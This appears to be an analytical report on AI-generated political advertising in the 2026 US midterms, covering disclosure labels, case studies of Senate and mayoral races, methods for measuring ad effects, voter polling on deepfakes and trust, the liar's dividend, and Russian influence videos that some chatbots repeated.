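Labels were too rare to have weakened the 2026 ads much as a group. In September unlabelled ads accounted for 78% of the spending on AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had found. If an unlabelled AI ad moves its viewers by one percentage point, and spending is a fair guide to how many people saw each ad, then labels that halved an ad's effect would reduce the average across all the ads to 0.89 points (0.78 + 0.22 × 0.5). Even if labels eliminated the effect, the average would be 0.78 points.

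Labels could reduce the average effect further if they made ads backfire. If every labelled ad lost its sponsor one point, the average would be 0.56 points. The average would fall to zero if each labelled ad lost its sponsor about 3.5 points, which is hard to reconcile with the small effects Brennen found. The true share of spending on labelled ads may also be lower than 22%, because the project is more likely to miss unlabelled ads.

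Some viewers of unlabelled ads could tell from news coverage or from looking closely that the ads used AI. Knowing this might have weakened the ads' effect, as a label would, but probably not by much, because deepfakes still influence many viewers who have been explicitly warned about them.

The laws may have had more influence on the ads that campaigns chose to make. A candidate who fears a fine might drop a realistic fake, or make it absurd enough to pass as satire. If that happened often, voters saw ads that were less deceptive, and perhaps less persuasive, than they would have seen without the laws. Researchers would have to compare similar races in states with and without such laws to measure this effect. The many unlabelled ads suggest that any deterrent was limited.

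## Races with prominent AI ads and what the results can show

Republicans attacked the Democratic Senate candidates James Talarico in Texas, Jon Ossoff in Georgia and Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan with AI-generated ads in 2026, and all three won. Spencer Pratt, who shared AI videos promoting his campaign for mayor of Los Angeles, lost. The Democrats' wins don't show that the ads against them failed. They won by between 7 and 18 points, and an advantage in ordinary advertising rarely moves a Senate result by more than about one point, so they would almost certainly have won whether the ads hurt them slightly, had no effect or helped them.

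### Texas

The Texas Tribune (2026) reviewed five months of candidates' Facebook and YouTube ads and found that candidates in both parties were using AI before the March 3 primaries. In mid-January, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton posted a video of Senator John Cornyn, his rival for the Republican nomination, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. Cornyn posted an unlabelled AI video of a third Republican, Wesley Hunt, as a show dog, and AI images of Talarico as a vampire named "Taxula". Crockett released her ad with the AI-enlarged crowd in February, during her own Senate campaign.

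Crockett lost the Democratic primary to Talarico, who received 52.4% of the vote. Paxton beat Cornyn in a runoff on May 26 with 63.8%. Judging ads by results is easier in a primary in one respect, because a national swing towards one party does not help one Republican against another. But Paxton and Cornyn had both used AI, and President Trump endorsed Paxton a week before the runoff, which probably affected the result far more than a dancing video from January.

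The National Republican Senatorial Committee released its synthetic video of Talarico reading his old posts on March 11, eight days after the primary. In June, Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-generated ads about him over several days and announced that it would spend a six-figure sum on one of them, the *Sound of Music* parody, according to FiftyPlusOne. Another shows Talarico at a border fence, rolling out a mat that reads "Everybody is welcome". Tuquero (2026) pointed out that Talarico had said the border should have both a welcome mat and "a lock on the door", which the ad left out.

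By June 22 the group's AI ads had appeared on Facebook users' screens about 1.4 million times. In the county election returns described earlier, one viewing of a Senate television ad moved vote share by 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points. If each Facebook impression had the same effect, the ads would have gained 140 to 280 votes. The ads also had millions of views elsewhere online, but nobody knows how many of those viewers could vote in Texas.

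Talarico's spokesperson accused Paxton and "special interests in DC" of distorting the candidate's likeness because they could not win on the facts. By the autumn, when Paxton's campaign was running its ad about rewriting Genesis, Talarico was addressing the AI ads in his own advertising. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes an ad in which Talarico walks through a dim warehouse among television sets playing the attacks on him. He denies belonging to the Chinese Communist Party or supporting sex-change surgery for children, and says he does not need AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". A second ad accuses Paxton of "selling off Texas" for data centres and includes the notice "Made by humans, not AI".

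Democratic strategists told Shuham that the cost of living, corporate power and authenticity mattered more to voters than any advantage Republicans could gain from synthetic video. Karthik Ganapathy, who co-founded a Democratic group that wants limits on AI, said many Americans feel they are "on the losing side" of the technology. This may explain why Talarico put the notice on an ad about data centres, where he could criticise both the AI industry and Paxton's ads. More than 1,000 people have taken a National Democratic Training Committee course that advises candidates and campaign staff against making fake videos of opponents. Some Democrats, including Crockett, still used AI in their ads.

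Nobody appears to have published a test of either reply. The warehouse ad may have hurt Talarico a little by showing the accusations to people who had missed them the first time, but it may also have made Paxton look dishonest, and the two effects could easily cancel out. In the New York University experiment on labels, viewers thought less of an attacker once they knew the attack was synthetic, which they can also learn from the target's reply.

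Talarico won by 55.1% to 43.0%, a margin of about 1.2 million votes. He is the first Democrat to win a US Senate race in Texas since 1988, according to Cobler (2026), *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*.

It was also the most expensive Senate race in history. Talarico raised more than $146 million, and super PACs backed by Elon Musk spent more than $200 million supporting Paxton. Citizens for Sanity's six-figure purchase was less than a third of 1% of those sums combined. At the $200 per vote that Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw estimated for Senate races, it would have gained fewer than 5,000 votes. At that price, even the $187 million that Deck reported for the whole country would have gained fewer votes than Talarico's margin in Texas. AI ads would have needed to be far more persuasive than ordinary ones for Paxton to win, so his defeat is evidence only against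 very large effects.

### Georgia

In November 2025, Mike Collins, a Republican congressman, released a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff mocking farmers and defending a government shutdown, according to CBS News' *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff* (2025). The fake Ossoff says he has "only seen a farm on Instagram", which the real Ossoff never said. Ossoff's campaign responded that "Georgians don't take well to people who lie to them", according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*. Collins defended the ad by saying his team was "doing it just like the White House". The amount his campaign spent on the video does not appear to be public.

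Collins made the deepfake before he had his party's nomination, which he won in a runoff the following June. He may have made it partly to impress Republican primary voters and donors, and the November result can't show whether it impressed them. Any effect on general election voters had almost a year to fade before they voted.

A second AI ad came from the Senate Leadership Fund, a political action committee that works to expand the Republican majority. It showed Ossoff having beauty treatments at a salon and covering up his "ugly record". According to eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026), the ad had no AI label and Ossoff demanded its removal. In September he told the television network C-SPAN that such videos were "a slippery slope toward the destruction of truth in political debate".

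Ossoff beat Collins 59.0% to 41.0%. Republicans had initially seen the race as one of their best chances to defeat a Democratic senator (Radcliffe, 2026, *Democrats score early win with Jon Ossoff over Mike Collins in Georgia*). Someone could cite this 18-point loss as evidence that deepfakes backfire, especially since Collins drew criticism for a video that showed Ossoff saying things he never said, even though it included an AI disclaimer.

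The deepfake about farms probably made little difference to the margin, which other parts of the campaign explain better. *Inside Jon Ossoff's two-year strategy* (Bluestein, 2026) describes how the senator worked for nearly two years to get a weaker opponent and shape the politics of the race. Within minutes of the runoff, Ossoff called Collins a "notorious bigot, antisemite, and extremist". Democrats also publicised reports linking Collins' son-in-law and other associates to white nationalism and antisemitism, according to Radcliffe. Collins condemned hate speech and said these were not his views. The two candidates also disagreed about tariffs, taxes and cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

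### Michigan

Axios reported that the Republican Senate committee ran an AI-generated ad in the style of a video game against the Democratic Senate candidates in Michigan. The harshest of the state's AI ads came later, from Front Line Action, a political action committee aligned with Republican senator Ted Cruz. That ad shows El-Sayed, who is Muslim, playing a board game with two people in traditional Arab scarves and laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". It also includes an invented family photograph of him with four women in head-to-toe veils. Front Line Action labelled the ad AI-generated.

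Front Line Action reported spending a little over $92,000 on advertising against El-Sayed. At $200 per vote, that would gain about 460 votes. News reports must have shown the ad to many more people than the paid advertising did, but some of them, such as viewers of the South African broadcaster eNCA, were unlikely to be voters in the race.

El-Sayed beat the Republican, Mike Rogers, for the open seat (Associated Press, 2026, *Abdul El-Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan U.S. Senate race*). He received 52.6% of the vote to Rogers' 45.4%, a margin of about 341,000 votes. The state's canvassing board certified the election unanimously on November 23, although some members of the public questioned its integrity (CBS News, 2026, *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifies midterm election results*). No candidate had asked for a recount by that afternoon (Jackson, 2026, *Michigan certifies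 November election results after record-breaking turnout*).

The group's spending would have had to be more than 700 times as effective as ordinary Senate advertising to reverse the result. An ad ten times as effective as usual would still have looked like a failure, because the result would have been the same.

### Los Angeles

Pratt is the only one of the four candidates whose own side prominently used AI. Fans made most of the videos, so there is no spending figure to compare with his votes.

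The day after the June 2 primary, Pratt, a former reality television personality, was in second place and on course for the November runoff. Mayor Karen Bass led with 35.0%, and Nithya Raman, a city council member, was gaining on Pratt (MyNewsLA, 2026, *Pratt On Track to Face Off Incumbent Bass*). By June 8, with about 93% of the vote counted, Bass had 34.3% and Raman 28.6% (Chakraborty, 2026, *LA mayoral primary results*). Bass and Raman advanced to the runoff (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026, *Spencer Pratt eliminated from race for LA mayor*). Voting had ended on June 2, so Pratt lost second place because of the order in which officials counted the ballots, not because of a late change of opinion.

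Both supporters and sceptics of AI videos can cite this result. Pratt came close to a runoff in a field of 14 candidates, and he might have finished much further back without the videos. But he was already famous, and fame can win votes without AI. FiftyPlusOne speculated that the videos were mainly good for spreading among online influencers who already supported him. Many of those influencers presumably couldn't vote in Los Angeles, so the videos could have made Pratt a national figure without winning him many votes in the city.

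### Polls before and after an ad

If an ad changes many minds, the polls should move after it comes out. Talarico kept a narrow lead in the Texas polls throughout the campaign, so none of the ads changed who was leading. In Georgia, Ossoff's lead grew in the months after the deepfake, but the Republican runoff and the attacks on Collins also happened during that time.

Polls are too imprecise to reveal small shifts in support. Suppose one poll ends the day before an ad first airs and another begins a week later, each with a margin of error of 3.4 points for each candidate's share of the vote. The margin of error for the lead is about twice as large, or 6.8 points, and for the change in the lead between the two polls it is about 9.6 points. If the ad moved one voter in a hundred from one candidate to the other, the lead would change by two points, and the polls would be unlikely to detect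 it.

Averaging many polls reduces random error but not the errors that pollsters share. Talarico won by 12 points, much more than his lead in the polls. Opinion may have shifted at the very end, or pollsters may have misjudged who would vote. The gap between the polls and the result was far larger than the likely effect of any ad.

Polls that interview the same people twice are better for this purpose because they show who changed their mind. Even then, the people who remember an ad differ from those who don't. For example, someone who follows politics closely is more likely to have noticed a deepfake of Talarico and less likely to change sides because of it.

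### Comparisons within a state

Other races in the same state are a better comparison than the national result, because all the candidates faced the same electorate on the same day. Anything that moved the whole state towards the Democrats should have affected every race. The table shows the Democratic lead in percentage points.

| State | Senate race with prominent AI ads | Another statewide race | All House races in the state |
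|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 12.1 | 6.5 (attorney general) | 5.7 |
| Georgia | 18.1 | 8.7 (governor) | 12.4 |
| Michigan | 7.1 | 10.9 (governor) | 8.9 |

Judged only by vote totals, AI ads appear to have backfired badly in Texas and Georgia and worked in Michigan. In Texas, Talarico received about 312,000 more votes than Nathan Johnson, the Democrat who won the race for attorney general, and Paxton received about 253,000 fewer than Johnson's Republican opponent. In Georgia, Ossoff received about 195,000 more votes than Keisha Lance Bottoms, the Democrat who won the governorship. In Michigan, El-Sayed received about 93,000 fewer votes than Jocelyn Benson, who won the governorship.

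The candidates' backgrounds are a more plausible explanation for these gaps than the ads. The Republican-controlled Texas House impeached Paxton in 2023. The state Senate acquitted him, but Cornyn had spent much of the primary reminding Republicans of his legal troubles. In Michigan, Benson was already secretary of state, while El-Sayed had run a county health department. If Front Line Action's ad caused El-Sayed's shortfall, it cost about one dollar per vote, 1/200 of what ordinary Senate advertising costs per vote.

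The comparison races also had AI ads. Burt Jones used an ad made entirely by AI in his campaign for governor of Georgia and later lost the Republican runoff to Rick Jackson. Other AI-generated ads in the state showed Republican candidates fighting each other. If those ads affected Jackson's standing in November, the governor's race is a poor baseline for the Senate race.

If a study compared votes or poll movements in races with and without AI ads across enough states, differences between candidates might average out. No published study appears to have attempted this.

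### An effective ad in a losing campaign

Even a careful study of many races would have to account for the national swing. Suppose a Republican would win 52% of the vote in an ordinary year, but a five-point national swing towards the Democrats reduces this to 47%. An outside group then runs an AI-generated ad that gains the Republican one point, and the Republican loses 48% to 52%.

In an electorate of 500,000, the ad persuades 5,000 people to switch to the Republican, which is the effect the group paid for. This cuts the margin of defeat from 30,000 votes to 20,000, but the Republican still loses, and reporters may well describe the ad as a failure. If the swing had been only two and a half points, the same ad would have raised the Republican's share from 49.5% to 50.5% and decided the race.

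Comparing this race with others can make an estimate of the ads' effect better or worse. The table below includes two safer Republican seats with no AI ads. One has the same swing as the first race, and the other has a smaller swing.

| | Race A, with the AI ad | Race B, no AI ad | Race C, no AI ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share in an ordinary year | 52% | 60% | 60% |
| Swing against Republicans | 5 points | 5 points | 3 points |
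| Gain from the AI ad | 1 point | none | none |
| Republican share on election day | 48% | 55% | 57% |
| Total change | −4 points | −5 points | −3 points |

Republicans lost the race with the AI ad and won the other two. Comparing changes in vote share is more reliable than counting wins and losses. Comparing A with B gives the correct answer of one point in the ad's favour, but comparing A with C gives one point against it, because the difference in swing is counted as an effect of the ad.

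This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the races would have shifted by the same amount without the ads. In 2026, races often shifted by different amounts. The Democratic share of the House vote rose by about 12 points in Texas, 9 in Georgia and 5 in Michigan, though uncontested seats can distort these figures. The differences between these swings are several times the size of the effect a researcher would be trying to measure.

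### How sponsors choose their races

Sponsors of AI ads put most of their money into races that either party could win. In a year when one party does badly, it loses many of those races and keeps its safe ones. AI ads could therefore appear to hurt Republicans even if the ads helped them everywhere.

Sponsors also change their plans as the race develops. Radcliffe reports that Republicans moved resources away from Georgia as Ossoff's lead in the polls grew. When sponsors abandon hopeless races, the remaining ads are in races where their candidates are doing better, which makes the ads look effective. A candidate who is behind and short of money may instead try a provocative deepfake because it is cheap, which makes deepfakes look harmful to the candidates who use them. Nobody knows which was more common in 2026, so it isn't clear whether a simple comparison would make the ads look more or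 less effective than they were.

Party further complicates the comparison. Republican sponsors accounted for about nine-tenths of the spending on AI-generated ads, so comparing candidates supported by AI ads with those who weren't largely means comparing Republicans with Democrats. That would have made the ads look very ineffective in 2026, and would make them look very effective in a good Republican year. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing Republicans only with other Republicans, but races with AI ads would still differ from those without them in how close they were.

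The same sponsor usually also runs ordinary ads in the same places. If a group doubles its advertising in a state and a tenth of the new ads contain AI, any improvement could have come from the other nine-tenths. Voters who turned against Talarico after seeing an AI-generated version of him sing about transgender children might have reacted the same way to a narrator making the same accusation.

Ads do more when voters know little about the candidates, so the best-known races may be the wrong places to look for effects. The Texas Tribune describes an AI-generated parody by Kat Wall, who was challenging Republican state Representative Angelia Orr. It used deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping to portray Orr as their ally. But pollsters rarely survey state House races, and national reporters rarely cover them.

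Turnout figures are no easier to interpret. New York University's Center on Tech Policy suggested in October that AI-generated political content was probably better at mobilising voters and raising money than at changing votes, eNCA reported. Michigan had record turnout, but it also had open races for governor and senator, which could have drawn voters regardless of AI ads. The state's AI ads could also have mobilised El-Sayed's angry supporters as easily as his opponents.

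### A design that could measure the effect

Random assignment solves most of these problems, because chance decides where an ad runs instead of a strategist. Television ads can't easily go to one household and not the next, but a sponsor can buy them separately in each media market, the area that receives the same local stations. An experiment for a statewide campaign could work like this:

1. Researchers pair up media markets with similar past results and similar recent polls.
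2. In each pair they toss a coin. One market gets the AI-generated ad and the other gets an ordinary ad with the same script, with the same number of airings in the same weeks.
3. The sponsor keeps the rest of its advertising the same in both markets.
4. After the election, the researchers compare the certified results in the two sets of markets, using a method they published in advance.

A five-point swing and the candidates' reputations would then affect both sets of markets equally on average, so the comparison would isolate what AI added to the ad. To find out whether the ad had any effect, the researchers would need a third set with no ad.

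The main weakness is the small number of markets. Each market counts roughly as one observation, however many people live there. If results vary between markets by about two points for reasons unrelated to the ads, an experiment with ten markets in each group could reliably detect only effects of about 2.5 points or more. With 100 in each group it could detect effects of 0.8 points, but that would require a sponsor with ads in many states. Adjusting for past results would help somewhat. Online experiments can randomise smaller areas, as Coppock, Green and Porter did with Facebook and Instagram ads by ZIP code in Florida in 2018.

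An experiment of this kind measures the effect of paying to show an ad in a particular place. If people share the video or see it on the news, it will also reach markets that were not meant to see it, and the measured effect will be too small. This would be a serious problem for a video like the Citizens for Sanity parody, which had a large free audience online.

The experiment could also miss backlash against the use of AI. Talarico told Texans in his replies that Paxton's side was using AI to lie about him. If voters across the state heard this and thought less of Paxton, he would lose support equally in markets with and without the AI ad. For example, the comparison could show that the ad gained him a point where it aired, even if the decision to use AI lost him two points statewide.

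Measuring that total effect would require randomly assigning whole races. A party committee could randomly choose some of its House candidates and make AI-generated ads only for them. It would need many races because candidates differ so much, and it would have to persuade candidates to let chance decide part of their advertising.

Researchers who want to study 2026 have to use the ads that sponsors bought. The most promising method is probably to compare neighbouring counties on either side of a media market border, as Sides and colleagues did. The researchers would need to know how often each AI-generated ad aired in each market, and to find enough borders where the two sides saw similar amounts of ordinary advertising but different amounts of AI advertising. There may not be many such borders, because AI ads made up only about 3% of the total that year.

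## What voters said about AI ads and trust

In polls during the 2026 campaign, nearly all voters objected to deepfakes of candidates, and about two in five said AI ads had fooled them. These answers show voters disliked the ads, but are weak evidence of whether the ads changed votes. It is even harder to tell whether the ads reduced trust or deepened divisions, because the best available poll on trust ended before sponsors had spent most of their money.

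### What voters told pollsters

In a Marist University survey of March 2–4, cited by FiftyPlusOne, 85% of Americans thought that AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms.

By October, many voters believed that AI ads had misled them. Rafferty (2026), in *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*, reported the results of a Scripps News and Talker Research poll on October 14. The version on the Scripps News website puts the figure at 40%. What voters meant by "fooled" matters more than this difference. Someone who took an AI-made street scene for real footage might well say they had been fooled, even though the mistake had no bearing on how to vote.

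The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants surveyed 1,568 likely voters about specific uses of AI. The table shows the share who called each use unacceptable, as reported in *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026).

| What the campaign does with AI | Unacceptable | Unacceptable even if disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a video of an opponent saying something they never said | 95% | 93% |
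| Generates a voice that sounds like its own candidate | 84% | 80% |
| Writes fundraising emails and texts | 51% | 46% |

Some of the association's members make these ads, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate voters' dislike of them. Disclosure lowered disapproval by only two to five points. Julie Sweet, the association's director of advocacy and industry relations, told Greenwood that voters accept AI for "back-office stuff" but worry more as it becomes a tool of deception.

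General questions like these can make voters sound stricter than they would be about a particular case. Four in five objected to a campaign cloning its own candidate's voice, even if the campaign disclosed it. The California candidate with laryngitis did this, and voters might have been more forgiving if the question had mentioned an illness.

Republicans are somewhat less hostile to AI than other Americans. In a poll cited by FiftyPlusOne, 22% of Republicans called AI mostly good and 27% called it mostly bad. This gives some support to Travis Ridout's explanation of why Republicans made most of the AI ads. But the question was about AI in general, and people who like using AI at work may still dislike deepfakes.

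### How well voters recognise AI

Only 20% of Americans said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, according to *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted from July 29 to August 10. Some political operatives were more confident, telling Axios in April that most voters can now tell what is real.

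The experiments described earlier support voters' doubts about their ability to spot AI. In the Utah Valley University study, only about one in six viewers recognised a synthetic video, and those who claimed to know deepfakes well did no better. In the Syracuse University study of commercials, 13% of participants suspected AI whether or not the ad contained any.

If voters are that bad at spotting AI, their estimates of how much of it they saw are almost useless. Suppose a voter sees 1,000 political ads, of which 30 contain AI, roughly in line with AI ads' share of spending in 2026. If she suspects 13% of the AI ads and 13% of the others, she will be right about 4 ads and wrong about 126, so about 97% of her suspicions will be wrong.

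Voters were probably better than this at recognising the best-known ads of 2026 as AI, since many were cartoonish and news reports had identified them. But nobody appears to have published a test of how well voters recognised the ads that ran.

A 2024 poll suggests that false suspicion is common outside experiments too. MacKenzie's *Fifty-five percent of voters say they've seen AI misinformation this election* describes a Morning Consult survey of 2,001 registered voters, conducted October 16–19, 2024, for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In the survey, 55% said they had seen AI-generated fake information during the presidential race, yet trackers found almost no spending on AI ads in that cycle.

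Some of those voters had presumably seen fakes on social media, which ad spending does not measure. A few viral images can reach many people, but most fakes don't go viral. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* found that deepfake posts drew fewer views than other posts among accounts of every political leaning. Some of the 55% had probably seen ordinary misinformation and assumed it was AI-generated.

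Voters who believed a deepfake and never found out can't tell a pollster that it fooled them, so the true share could be higher or lower than the 40% or 43% in the Scripps News poll.

AI-written text is also easy to overlook. In the consultants' survey, about four in ten voters had received election information from an AI-generated search summary, but only 53% of them knew that AI had written it, so nearly one voter in five got election information from AI without realising it. Only 11% of voters had deliberately asked an AI tool for election information during the campaign.

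### Why opinions of an ad are weak evidence of persuasion

When a pollster asks voters whether an ad changed their opinion of a candidate, the voters can only guess what they would have thought without it. An experiment with a control group doesn't depend on those guesses.

Party loyalty makes the guesses less accurate. A committed Republican may sincerely say that the *Sound of Music* parody made him less likely to vote for James Talarico, even though he was never going to vote for him. Suppose 1,000 people see an attack ad and 300 of them say it put them off the candidate. If 290 of those already opposed the candidate and the ad made the other 10 switch sides, the poll result is 30%, but the ad reduced the candidate's support by one percentage point.

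Many people also underestimate how much advertising affects them. They tend to think that the media influence others more than themselves, which communication researchers call the third-person effect. Voters who say an ad had no effect on them may therefore be wrong too. A poll could still be right if the errors in both directions cancelled out, but nobody could tell from the poll alone.

Disapproval of AI ads is also a poor guide to how people vote. In a national survey, 95% of likely voters called videos like Mike Collins' deepfake of Jon Ossoff unacceptable, yet Collins received 41% of the vote in Georgia. If Georgia's voters hold similar views, at most 5% find such a video acceptable, so at least 36 of his 41 percentage points came from people who don't. Many of them may never have seen the video, and others presumably cared more about their party.

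Sweet's practical question to Greenwood was about getting "to 50 percent plus one". A tactic that nearly everyone disapproves of can still gain a campaign votes if the people it offends vote as they would have anyway.

### Did AI ads damage trust?

CNA's experts suspected that AI ads deepen divisions and reduce trust. These harms may not show up in the vote count, because an ad can make people more cynical about politics without changing whom they support.

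Before the election, Nathaniel Persily, co-director of the Stanford Law AI Initiative, told Axios that Americans were already losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI makes this worse. He expects people who see more artificial media to become worse at telling true from false, and possibly to care less about the difference.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, stressed that constant vigilance is tiring, so people may start to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise. She also thought Ken Paxton had taken an unnecessary risk with his deepfake of Talarico, because distrust of AI is one of the few things that the left and right share. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 15–18, cited by FiftyPlusOne, 10% of respondents thought AI was having a positive impact on society.

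Cailin O'Connor was concerned that bad feelings about a public figure can persist even when viewers know the footage is synthetic. Her claim has the most experimental support of the three, but the studies behind it measured opinions of the person in the video, so they don't directly show that such videos make the country more divided.

Susan Hyde, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned whether voters can make informed choices when they can no longer trust the information they receive. Her comments appeared in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

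Polling so far shows little sign of a sudden collapse in trust. AP-NORC found that 37% of Americans thought it was easy to know whether information is true, about the same as in 2024, and that Americans still relied on data and expertise to judge what is factual. Over the same two years, spending on AI ads grew from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars.

The poll could easily have missed a smaller change, though. Its margin of error was 4.1 points. If the 2024 poll was about as precise, the margin for the change between the two polls is 4.1 × √2, or 5.8 points, so trust could have fallen by several points without the results clearly showing it. The interviews also ended on August 10, and more than half of the reported spending on AI ads probably came later.

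Widespread worry about fakes also predates the ads. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) cites a 2019 survey in which 90% of the public said that altered videos and images cause confusion. Marist's 2026 figure of 85% comes from a different question, but it is hardly evidence of a surge in concern.

The best evidence on division comes from the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment, in which removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation. The small share of ads that used AI in 2026 therefore probably didn't divide the country much over a similar period. But the 2020 ads were mostly conventional, and many deepfakes also spread through free sharing and news coverage. A six-week experiment also can't detect damage that builds up over several elections.

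Even a clear fall in trust would be hard to attribute to AI ads, because voters also saw AI fakes that were not ads and heard politicians attack the press. The change of president seems to have affected trust too, since AP-NORC found that Democrats and Republicans had traded places in their trust of federal agencies since 2024. A shift like that could easily hide a small effect from ads.

Researchers could separate the causes by hiding AI-made political videos from a random group of social media users for several months, and asking them and the other users the same questions about trust before and after. This would miss part of the harm Kreps describes, because people who never see a deepfake still hear that deepfakes are everywhere and may start doubting real videos as a result.

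### The liar's dividend

Persily told Axios that he worries less about fakes deceiving people than about dishonest politicians dismissing real evidence as fake. The advantage they gain by doing so is called the liar's dividend, and Donald Trump and Mark Robinson both sought it in 2024.

Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to measure how people react when a politician falsely calls a real scandal fake news or a deepfake. Most participants read about real scandals involving American politicians, while 3,467 learned about them from video. Some then saw a response in which the politician made this false claim. The researchers compared it with other responses, including an apology, a plain denial and silence.

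The researchers tested two versions of the false claim. One appeals to uncertainty, as Spain's foreign minister did in 2017 when he responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos. The other rallies supporters against an enemy, as the American mayor Jim Fouts did when he accused his opponents of releasing "phony tapes" of him.

Both versions raised support for the politician when the scandal appeared in text, and they worked across party lines. They helped the politician more than an apology or silence did. But they were only "at least as effective" as a plain denial, so it isn't clear how much a politician gains by blaming a deepfake instead of just saying the story is untrue. Fact-checking could eliminate the gain.

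The researchers had expected the claims to work by making people doubt the scandal, but the evidence for this was mixed. Some supporters may have just wanted a reason to stay loyal. The claims generally did not reduce trust in the media, which is some evidence against the idea that each false claim of a "deepfake" lowers trust. But a single exposure in a survey is a weak test of that idea.

The claims mostly failed against video, though blaming opponents did help in one experiment. This finding is the most likely to be out of date, because Schiff and colleagues first submitted the paper in April 2022, when few Americans had seen a convincing political deepfake. Voters who have since watched a realistic fake of Talarico or Ossoff have more reason to believe a politician who says a video isn't real.

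Voters may still want a plausible story before they believe a politician's claim that a recording is fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes the case of Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician who claimed in July 2023 that an authentic recording was an AI fake. Fewer people believed him than were fooled by an actual deepfake. One commenter told him that he did not have enough status or influence for anyone to bother faking him.

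In Texas, Republicans may have given Talarico a mild version of the liar's dividend. Some lines in their deepfakes came from things he had really written or said, but the synthetic footage let him respond by attacking the use of AI. Kreps thought Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotes without it. A voter who heard only Talarico's reply could have concluded that the quotes were fake too.

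The clearest case in 2026 of real footage being mistaken for a deepfake involved Nafisa Fai, a Somali immigrant and county commissioner running for chair of Washington County, Oregon. On October 10 she spoke at an event in Minneapolis, and right-wing accounts then circulated a video showing her in front of an upside-down American flag. On October 19 the Oregon Journalism Project, a nonprofit newsroom, published a story calling the video a deepfake.

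It was real. According to the Oregon Journalism Project's *Editor's Note, October 20*, a supporter of Fai's campaign had given the newsroom a different video, in which the flag was the right way up. Readers noticed the conflict, and the newsroom then obtained new images showing that the flag had been upside down. It withdrew the story the next day. A second outlet that had republished the story also retracted it, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *Editor’s note* (2026).

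The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake* (2026) describes the image that the newsroom published as manipulated. The image was supposed to prove that the viral video was fake, but the video was real. In its retraction, the newsroom doesn't accuse Fai of knowing that the image was manipulated, and she may have gained nothing from it, since the correction drew new attention to the flag. The false story lasted only about a day because other people had filmed the event. If the video had been the only recording of a private conversation, a newsroom would have had no other footage to check it against.

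## Foreign influence operations that used AI

Russian operators spent the last two months of the 2026 campaign spreading AI-generated videos against Democrats. Two of their main targets, James Talarico in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio, won their Senate races. Investigators also exposed Chinese and Iranian operations that used AI, but these mostly dealt with other subjects. According to CNA, foreign meddling did not seem to sway the result. This is probably true of the operations that investigators found, but the US government disclosed much less about foreign activity in 2026 than in 2024.

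An influence operation is a covert, coordinated effort, often by a foreign state, to shape opinion in another country. Election interference is different. It means disrupting the vote or the count, for example by hacking a voter database, as James Lindsay explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*

US intelligence officials found no evidence that a foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the 2024 election, Matishak (2026) reported in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*. They did find influence campaigns by Russia, China and Iran. The finding of no successful interference seems to be mainly about the voting system, and it leaves open whether Russian videos changed anyone's mind.

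### Russia

On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a supposed former student of Talarico's falsely accused him of sexual assault. The video used the name of a real man, who said he was not the person in it, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). The video about Brown imitated a newscast and used photographs of his former staff. In *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story published by MPR News, a former intern called the claims the video attributed to her "completely made up."

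Hany Farid, a Dartmouth professor who studies deepfakes, concluded that AI had probably generated the Talarico video. He thought the Brown video probably involved AI too, but called it a "fairly low-tech fake".

Researchers at Clemson University and the companies Graphika and Alethea attributed the Talarico video to a Russian network they call Storm-1516, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). Clemson's Darren Linvill pointed out that both videos resembled the network's 2024 clips, and that accounts sharing the recent material had shared Storm-1516 content before. In 2024 the network spread a similar false accusation about Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president.

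This evidence is circumstantial, because an American who liked the earlier clips might share the new ones too, and anyone can copy a style. But three teams reached the same conclusion. A classified report sent to Congress around the same time also described Russia using AI to discredit candidates, according to two lawmakers who received it. The Russian embassy did not immediately respond to the Associated Press and has denied interfering in the past.

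The morning after the video appeared, Google's AI Overview and Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false accusation when NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked about it. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it. Jessica Brandt, who describes the episode in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, blames a "data void", the period after a new claim appears when reliable sources have not yet addressed it. She doesn't know whether Storm-1516 meant to reach chatbots or did so by luck.

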